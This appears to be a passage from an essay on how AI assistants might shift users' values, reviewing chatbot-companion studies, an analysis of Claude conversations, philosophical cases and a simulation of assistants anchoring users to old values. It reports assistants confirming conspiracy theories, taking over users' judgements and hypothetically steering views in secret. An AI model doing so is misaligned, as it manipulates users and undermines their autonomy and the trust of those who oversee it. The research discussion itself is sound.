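Studies of longer use have mostly measured well-being and social life. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to spending less time with other people. They corrected statistically for the 63% who did not return, but they did not assign people to use the service, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they were already growing lonelier.

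Randomized experiments avoid this problem, but they have been short. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether the companion app Replika helped or harmed people's relationships. One group chatted with the app for three weeks while another played word games, and the researchers checked on both groups four weeks later. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot once a week for a month and reported how they saw it. Neither study ran long enough to detect a gradual change in someone's values over several years.

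The preprint *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) claims the effect in its title. The claim will be stronger if other researchers can replicate the result and show that people also act on their new answers. None of the other studies described here shows that an AI system has lastingly changed anyone's values, but this is weak evidence that it does not happen, because few of them measured values.

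### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used language models to assess 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant could harm a user: distorting her picture of reality, making moral judgements for her, or taking over actions that ought to express her own values, such as writing to her partner. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mainly rated the potential for these harms.

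Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Personal topics carried more risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories the assistant had confirmed. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways they then disowned. Some had sent a message the assistant had written and immediately regretted it, making comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in this sample of a user whose moral judgements were no longer their own. They warn that this proves little, because their method depends on users noticing the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation.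 A user whose values had really shifted would probably not see the shift as harm.

Users' ratings have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values or made moral judgements that were not their own. The ratings therefore reflected only the harms that users recognised.

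The analysis did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so we do not know how many of the satisfied users later changed their minds. The ratings also can't show whether users would have preferred a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a model that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select the highest-scoring ones. On these artificial prompts, at least, selecting answers this way made little difference to how often the assistant took over, so the model did not discourage the behaviour.

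### Moral judgements that change without an AI system

People's moral judgements also vary when nobody is trying to influence them, and a study of AI influence has to allow for this. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in ways such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who made 60 choices in each of at least three sessions within about two weeks.

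Six of the cases came up twice in every session, so someone who completed five sessions judged each of them ten times. If she chose the first patient eight times and the second twice, she departed from her usual answer 20% of the time. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the choice was hard.

Some people changed by relying more and more on the consideration they found most important. Others kept using many considerations but kept changing how much each one counted. AI models that learned from a person's earlier choices predicted this second group much less accurately. One kind of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable people than for the most stable, and its predictions mostly got worse over time.

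Keswani and colleagues argue that when a person's judgements change, the reason for the change should determine whether an AI system follows the earlier judgements, the later ones, some combination, or none of them. Suppose a woman starts by comparing patients on eight points and ends by looking only at the years of life each would gain. If she has worked out what matters to her, the system should follow her later choices. If she has got tired, it should follow the earlier ones. Her choices look the same either way, so the researchers suggest collecting people's reasons as well.

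One way to do this is to show her both sets of choices and ask which she stands by. This again relies on a later self, but one less suspect than the altered Bob, since nobody running the survey gained by changing her mind. The study shows how much moral answers about imaginary choices can vary within a fortnight, which is a useful baseline, but it can't show how people's values change over years.

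### Martin and Ruth

Even if researchers could measure an assistant's effect on someone's values exactly, they would still have to decide whether the effect was acceptable. Two invented cases show why this is difficult. Martin belongs to an extremist group that blames a minority for the country's problems. He asks his assistant about the group's claims, checks the sources it gives him, and after a year leaves the group. He now values his friendships with people he used to despise. Ruth used to take pride in making her own decisions. After two years with an assistant, she asks it about almost everything and sees less of her friends. She is content, and she no longer thinks that deciding for oneself matters much.

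Martin and Ruth both approve of how they have changed, though their earlier selves would have objected. Yet most people would welcome Martin's change and worry about Ruth's. A test for acceptable influence should either explain this difference in reaction or show that it is a prejudice.

It isn't obvious how to tell whether Ruth is dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match young adults' own reports of how dependent they were. Those who used chatbots to improve their abilities were also more likely to feel dependent. Perhaps people notice their dependence most when they still care about doing things themselves, in which case Ruth's contentment would make her less likely to report it. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance as a risk factor for harm, not a harm in itself. People often defer to doctors, for example, without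 losing anything they value.

### Whether the person directs the change

In essays from 2023 on what she calls the value change problem, the researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. In her account, as in history-based accounts of autonomy, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, and in particular on whether the person directs it herself. She warns that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes and prevent legitimate ones.

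Martin's change seems legitimate on this account because he asked the questions, checked the answers and could have stopped at any time. It would seem illegitimate if the assistant had invented evidence, or had secretly decided to get him out of the group and steered unrelated conversations towards that goal. The second danger also matters here, because an assistant that repeated Martin's opinions back to him could keep him in the group when he would otherwise have begun to doubt it, even if it never deceived him.

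Ruth also took each step freely. The case against her assistant is that she has lost the habit of making up her own mind, which she would need to reconsider how she lives. But adults are entitled to hand over some decisions, and few people would call a nun's change illegitimate just because she vowed obedience. The nun, though, takes her vow deliberately and knows roughly what she is giving up, while Ruth probably never decided to become someone who asks before choosing a birthday present. It would be much harder to object to Ruth's change if she had foreseen it at the start and could easily go back.

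### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a system misses if it considers only preferences. They want AI systems to meet the standards of their roles, and would not judge either change by whether it satisfied the person's preferences.

In Martin's case, much depends on what kind of AI service he was using. If he asks a general assistant whether the group's crime figures are correct, it should tell him that they are false, but it should not secretly try to change his politics. A service that helps people leave extremist groups may go much further, because its users know what it is for. This approach would also give the minority that Martin's group threatens a say in the standards, whereas Martin's own preferences, whether early or late, might give its members no weight.

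The role matters just as much for Ruth. A tutor whose pupil can't do arithmetic without him has failed, but nobody expects a calculator to teach arithmetic. It is less clear whether a general assistant is more like a tutor or a calculator. Users who want quick answers might want it to act like a calculator, while their friends and families might want it to act more like a tutor. The company that sells the assistant also has a stake, because it may earn more from customers who can't do without it. So the test identifies who would have to agree on an answer about Ruth, but it doesn't yet give one. If most of the users consulted had already become like her, they might see no problem.

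### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran come closest to offering a test that someone could calculate. Their Constructive Alignment lets a system promote a person's well-being only within five limits on how it influences her. These limits apply to Martin and Ruth roughly as follows.

| Limit | What it requires | Martin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, commitments and values do not conflict too much over time | May fail, since he is torn between loyalty and doubt for months | Passes easily once she stops valuing independence |
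| Reflective endorsement | Her final self does not regret what happened | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under some baseline | Fails if the baseline is staying in the group | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow | Passes | Passes unless she comes to overrate the assistant |
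| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her options | Passes | Protects her at first, but hardly applies once she is sure she is content |

Together, these limits favor Ruth's assistant over Martin's. Reflective endorsement cannot distinguish the two cases, because Kanwal and Tran judge a person's history by her final preferences. Inner coherence counts against Martin's case because changing one's mind about something important is usually uncomfortable, while Ruth's gradual loss of interest in independence causes little conflict.

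Bounded influence shows the problem most clearly. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and under a baseline, and add up the gaps over time. In symbols, the rule is

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ ≤ B,

where Δ is the gap at each time and B is the total influence they allow. Suppose we score Martin's attachment to the group from 0 to 10 every three months. Without the assistant it would stay at 9, and with the assistant it falls to 8, 6, 4 and 2. The gaps are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 16. Now score how much Ruth values deciding for herself. Without the assistant this would stay at 8, and with it the score falls to 7, 6, 5 and 4, so the gaps add up to 10. If B is 12, the rule forbids Martin's change and allows Ruth's.

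A second rule caps each gap separately. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap at any moment. If the cap were 4, a system could move someone three points overnight, as long as it then moved her at most one point further.

The baseline can be another source of influence instead of life without the system. Kanwal and Tran suggest, for example, comparing an educational system with a human tutor. We could compare Martin's assistant with a counsellor who helps people leave extremist groups. If the counsellor would have changed him just as much, the gaps are all zero and the assistant passes. We could compare Ruth's assistant with a mentor who would have raised her score from 8 to 9 within the first three months and kept it there. The gaps are then 2, 3, 4 and 5, totalling 14, and the assistant fails. These results match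 what most people think, but only because we chose each baseline knowing which change we wanted to allow. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, and that designers must first decide which changes count as improvements.

Epistemic integrity depends less on such decisions. Martin's hatred rested partly on crime figures that anyone can check, so the assistant corrected an error without deciding which values he should hold. Ruth's case can also depend on facts. If she believes the assistant's advice is nearly always good, a friend could go through its last hundred suggestions with her and see how they turned out. If the advice has served her well, though, epistemic integrity gives no reason to object.

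An experiment could provide evidence that none of these tests provides directly. Kanwal and Tran describe a study in which researchers randomly chose people to give up Facebook before the 2018 American election. Those people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Ruth could go without her assistant for a few months. If she practised deciding for herself and still preferred to rely on it, her approval would count for more, because the assistant would no longer be sustaining it. A single bad week without it would prove little, since she would be out of practice.

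Martin could do the same. If his new friendships lasted without the assistant's encouragement, that would be good evidence that they had become his own. If he drifted back to the group, it would suggest that the assistant had been sustaining his new outlook, but hardly anyone would conclude he had been wrong to leave it.

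## Changes in the values of a whole society

Martin could go without his assistant for a few months to see whether his new values lasted, but a generation can't do the same with the schools, laws and stories that formed it. Nearly everyone today approves of the abolition of slavery, for example, but people now grow up in societies that teach them slavery is wrong. Their approval might show that abolition was a change for the better, or only that the teaching worked.

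### Approval from people who came later

A woman who is glad she had a child remembers being childless, but almost nobody who approves of a social change from a century ago remembers what it replaced.

A society's values can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of people born before 1950 and 80% of people born later think couples should be free to divorce. When the older group makes up three-quarters of adults, 42.5% of adults hold this view (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 80). When it makes up only a quarter, 67.5% do (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 80). Approval has risen by 25 points because some people died and others grew up, so the rise doesn't show that anyone compared the two views and preferred the new one.

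Later generations may also owe their existence to the change. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees can reasonably be glad of her life and family, though she would have neither without the war. Her gladness is no better evidence about the war than the young mother's was about conceiving at fourteen.

The permission claim is even weaker. The woman whose neighbour borrowed her car could at least drop her own complaint. People who approve of a revolution a hundred years later can't drop the complaints of those it killed, and the revolutionaries couldn't consent on behalf of people not yet born. If 95% of a country eventually approves of its state religion, they can speak for themselves, but their approval doesn't excuse what the government did to the 5% who still refuse to attend its services.

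### Histories that vindicate a value

In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2000) proposed a way to assess such changes without counting who approves. He called the history of a change vindicatory if people with the later outlook can explain both outlooks and the move between them in terms that give both sides reason to see the move as an improvement. This is close to the test that Taylor and MacIntyre apply to a single life.

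Like Taylor, Williams thought that changes in science often meet this condition. One reason is that scientists on both sides of a dispute largely agree that they are looking for an explanation, even if they disagree about what counts as one.

Williams doubted that the rise of liberal ideas, such as equal rights, has a history of this kind. Liberals defeated the defenders of the old European order of kings and nobles, but he thought they had not necessarily won an argument. To win one, they would have had to show that liberal ideas better served an aim both sides shared, such as freedom or reason. But the change altered what people meant by freedom and reason. The old order fell because people lost confidence in its right to rule, which Williams distinguished from a failure to explain something.

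Without a vindicatory history, we can still say that the earlier outlook was wrong. Williams thought this would mean little more than that the outlook fails by arguments designed to make such outlooks fail, and he wondered whether "a tune as thin as this" was worth whistling. *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?* (Queloz 2017) distinguishes histories of discovery, progress and mere change. A society could approve of its current values after any of the three, since people also approve of values they hold by historical accident.

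### The abolition of slavery

Ohio State University's announcement of a lecture by philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes how the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century. Most people now think humanity learned something. Two hypothetical slaveholders can help show whether the history justifies the change in belief. One says the people he enslaves could not support themselves as free workers. The other says some people are born to serve, however capable they are.

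The first slaveholder has made a prediction, and events could prove him wrong by his own standards. Anderson (2014) writes in *The Quest for Free Labor* that every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, then experimented with systems of free labour. The freed people argued over the terms of their work, which partly corrected racist beliefs about them. If the second slaveholder really doesn't care how capable they are, these experiments give him no reason to change his mind. The history of abolition therefore vindicates it against some of its opponents but not all.

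Williams's condition also concerns only the people who held the earlier outlook, and many enslaved people never held it. They ran away and rebelled long before most free people had doubts about slavery. For them, abolition meant that others accepted a claim they had been making all along. So the case for abolition doesn't depend only on the approval of people whose values abolition shaped.

### A regime that teaches its young to approve of it

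Suppose a government seizes power, closes the opposition newspapers and makes every child attend schools that praise it. Forty years later, most adults are sincerely grateful to it. Its textbooks contain something like a vindicatory history, in which these adults' grandparents liked elections only because rich men had bribed them. But Williams's condition requires the grandparents to have reason to accept this account, and whether they do depends partly on the facts. If surviving diaries and court records show that the elections were honest, the textbook history does not meet the condition.

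Williams had a second test for such cases, the critical theory principle. Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that, under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. Otherwise the government would be using its power to justify its power. Williams thought that if a person discovers she accepts a moral claim only because someone's power made her, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

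According to Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams wanted to know whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. This is hard to find out, because children who didn't attend the regime's schools would have had some other upbringing. Democracies also have compulsory schools, which teach children that democracy is good. Under the principle, democrats' approval counts only if power is not the sole reason for it. A citizen who has read democracy's critics, voted a government out and talked to people from other countries probably has other reasons. The regime's graduates may have some too, for example if it built hospitals, but they have had little chance to hear the case against it.

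Aytac objects that the principle condemns too much. Some people accept a state because its power over others is part of their identity, as a citizen might support an empire because she is proud of its conquests. The state has not coerced her into this pride, so Aytac denies that it dominates her, yet the principle discounts her acceptance. He concludes that Williams's principle tests how people form beliefs, which is the wrong basis for judging whether a state is legitimate. This objection matters less here, because to know whether approval is evidence, we need to examine how people came to approve.

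### Moral progress without assuming present values

Anderson applies a similar idea to societies. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how we can tell whether a change in social norms is progress without assuming that our own norms are correct. Her answer is to evaluate the process that produced the change:

1. Some ways of changing one's mind, such as removing a bias or trying out a new way of living, are ways of learning.
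2. We can recognise them without deciding in advance which norms are right.
3. If a society changed its norms through such a process, we have reason to believe that the new norms are better.
4. Abolition came about partly through such a process.
5. So we have reason to believe that abolition was progress.

A slaveholder judging slavery is biased because he profits from it. Listening to enslaved people corrects for this bias, much as a court would not let one party decide a case. Such learning takes more than debate among philosophers. Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) stresses that learning about slavery took many years and many kinds of people, who acted as well as argued. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams also treats social movements, from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, as sources of moral inquiry.

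A sceptic will attack premise 2. Anderson thinks that experiments correct moral biases better when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Someone who believes in a natural hierarchy would say that letting labourers judge their masters introduces errors, and could accuse Anderson of building equality into her method and then finding that the method favours equality. People also have to interpret the experiments. A planter who measured success by sugar exports and a freed woman who measured it by control over her own time could draw opposite lessons from the same harvest. In the United States, slavery ended through a civil war, in which the winning side need not have learned more than the losing one.

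These objections weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Most believers in hierarchy already accept that people judge badly when their own money is at stake, and would apply this to a neighbour's lawsuit. Anderson's method can also count against the views of the people who won. She argues that because freed people took part, they gained more freedom than they would have had under the principles that many white abolitionists had worked out beforehand. But the method's conclusions are a matter of degree, and it is less informative about changes that came mostly through conquest or propaganda.

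Williams did not think that people need a vindicatory history to be committed to their values. He argued that the same history has made both us and our outlook, so we can identify with the outlook without pretending that any rational person would have chosen it. This argument may free a liberal from a pointless worry, but a loyal graduate of the regime's schools could make it too. To tell the two apart, we still have to look at what sustains each person's approval of their values.

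### Assistants that remember old values

If a society learns by trying new ways of living, anything that slows its members' changes of mind could slow the learning too. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, modelled this possibility in July 2026. In their model everyone has a personal AI assistant, and a person's values are a position in a space where similar values lie close together. The "environment" is also a position, representing the values that best suit current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. At each step:

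- the assistant updates its record of the user's values, closing a fraction *b* of the gap between the record and her present values;
- the assistant pulls her towards its record, closing a fraction *a* of the gap;
- she learns from experience, closing a fraction *w* of the gap between her values and the environment.

Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's record and E the environment. For a single user, leaving out the influence of other people,

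change in V = *a*(M − V) + *w*(E − V)

change in M = *b*(V − M).

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed *v*. Eventually the user and the record also move at speed *v*, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then becomes *v* = *b*(V − M), so the record is *v*/*b* behind the user. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = −*av*/*b* + *w*(E − V), and therefore

E − V = *v*(1 + *a*/*b*)/*w*.

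This agrees with the formula Tomašev and colleagues derive. If *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the user's lag is 0.01 × 5/0.1 = 0.5. Without the assistant, *a* is 0 and the lag is only 0.1. The record is 0.2 behind her, so the assistant pulls her back by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 at each step. To keep pace with the environment, she has to learn enough to move forward by 0.05 at each step. Her learning closes a tenth of the lag at each step, so the lag has to be 0.5.

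| Pull (*a*) | Assistant's learning rate (*b*) | User's lag behind the environment | Record's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.1 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

In the last two rows the assistant understands its user equally well, although the user is much further behind in one of them. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record differs from their values, and with the standard settings they would rely on it about 82% of the time in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because a user judges the assistant by how well it matches her, not by how well either of them fits the world.

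### What the simulations found

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, usually over 10,000 steps, with people influencing one another. When the environment drifted, a stronger pull left people further from it and worse off by the model's measure. When the environment changed suddenly, people took longer to recover under a stronger pull. Recovery times rose sharply where the pull was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

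In one run, the environment made a very large jump at step 30. With a pull of 0.1, people recovered quickly. With a pull of 0.5, they were still far behind and still using their assistants heavily when the run ended at step 150.

In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, a user left alone after a single jump always catches up eventually, although they describe these people as trapped. With their standard learning rates, the remaining gap ends up halving about every 89 steps if the pull is 0.5, every 32 steps if it is 0.1 and every 14 steps with no assistant. The lock-in they describe is therefore a long delay, unless the environment keeps moving.

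In an extension of the model, laws and customs follow what people currently value, so people who change slowly also slow down the environment. Suppose the model has the same settings that gave a lag of 0.5, and laws and customs close 5% of the gap between themselves and public opinion at each step. Outside conditions alone would move the environment at 0.01 a step, but it moves at about 0.0067 when people have no assistants and about 0.0029 when they do.

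These results depend on the assumption that people's values ought to move towards whatever suits their environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish a healthy change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong pull towards old values might protect people from a harmful change. Under the regime with the loyal schools, the values that suit the environment would be the ones the government rewards. In the model, a dissenter would be badly adapted, and an assistant that kept reminding her of her old convictions would be a cause of her failure to adapt. The model can therefore show how much assistants might slow a change, but not whether the change is for the better.

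The model also keeps the same people throughout, so it leaves out generational replacement. Replacement might reduce the lag if each new user's assistant started with an empty record, but it might not help much if the assistant started with a record of what the user's parents valued. The strength of the assistant's pull is an assumption, so the numbers show only how the parts of the model interact.

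### Freezing values or steering them

If people in 1750 had used such assistants, one that kept a slaveholder close to his recorded values would have made him slower to listen to abolitionists, and enslaved people would have suffered for every year of delay. Our society may well be making a serious mistake that we can't yet see, so we have a similar reason to fear freezing our values.

Making assistants update their records faster would reduce the lag without anyone choosing a direction, but a faster assistant also follows its user more readily into a harmful change. Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing the assistant's pull on a user whenever her values fall behind the environment and restoring it once they catch up. In a simulation, this let people move away from their old values after a sudden jump, particularly when the assistant also learned faster. Outside a simulation, somebody has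 to judge how far behind she is, which requires an opinion about what her values ought to be, so a developer who used this method to keep her values from freezing would also be steering them.

Steering can also happen when developers give every assistant the same fixed values. In another extension of the model, two groups live in conditions that suit opposite values, at +1 and −1, and developers set the assistants' values at 0. With a user's learning rate of 0.1, a pull of 0.2, and assistants that weight the developers' values and their users' values equally, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. Some convergence might be welcome, such as when one group had been persecuting the other. But if the developers are wrong, everyone moves in the wrong direction, and fewer people remain whose different way of life could reveal the mistake.

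Later approval can't settle which danger is worse, because people would probably come to approve of either outcome. Developers can't rely on their own foresight either. Williams thought we can imagine a future that has abandoned our most basic convictions, but can see it only as a loss, so developers who chose where society should end up would be choosing by the values of their own time.

Anderson's account suggests the more modest aim of protecting the conditions that let a society find its mistakes. Assistants could tell people about serious objections to their views, including objections from people their society ignores, and different communities could use assistants with different values. This approach would not be neutral, since a believer in hierarchy or a strict religious community might reject it. But dissenters could still argue with the majority, whereas assistants that all shared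 the same values would gradually reduce the number of dissenters.
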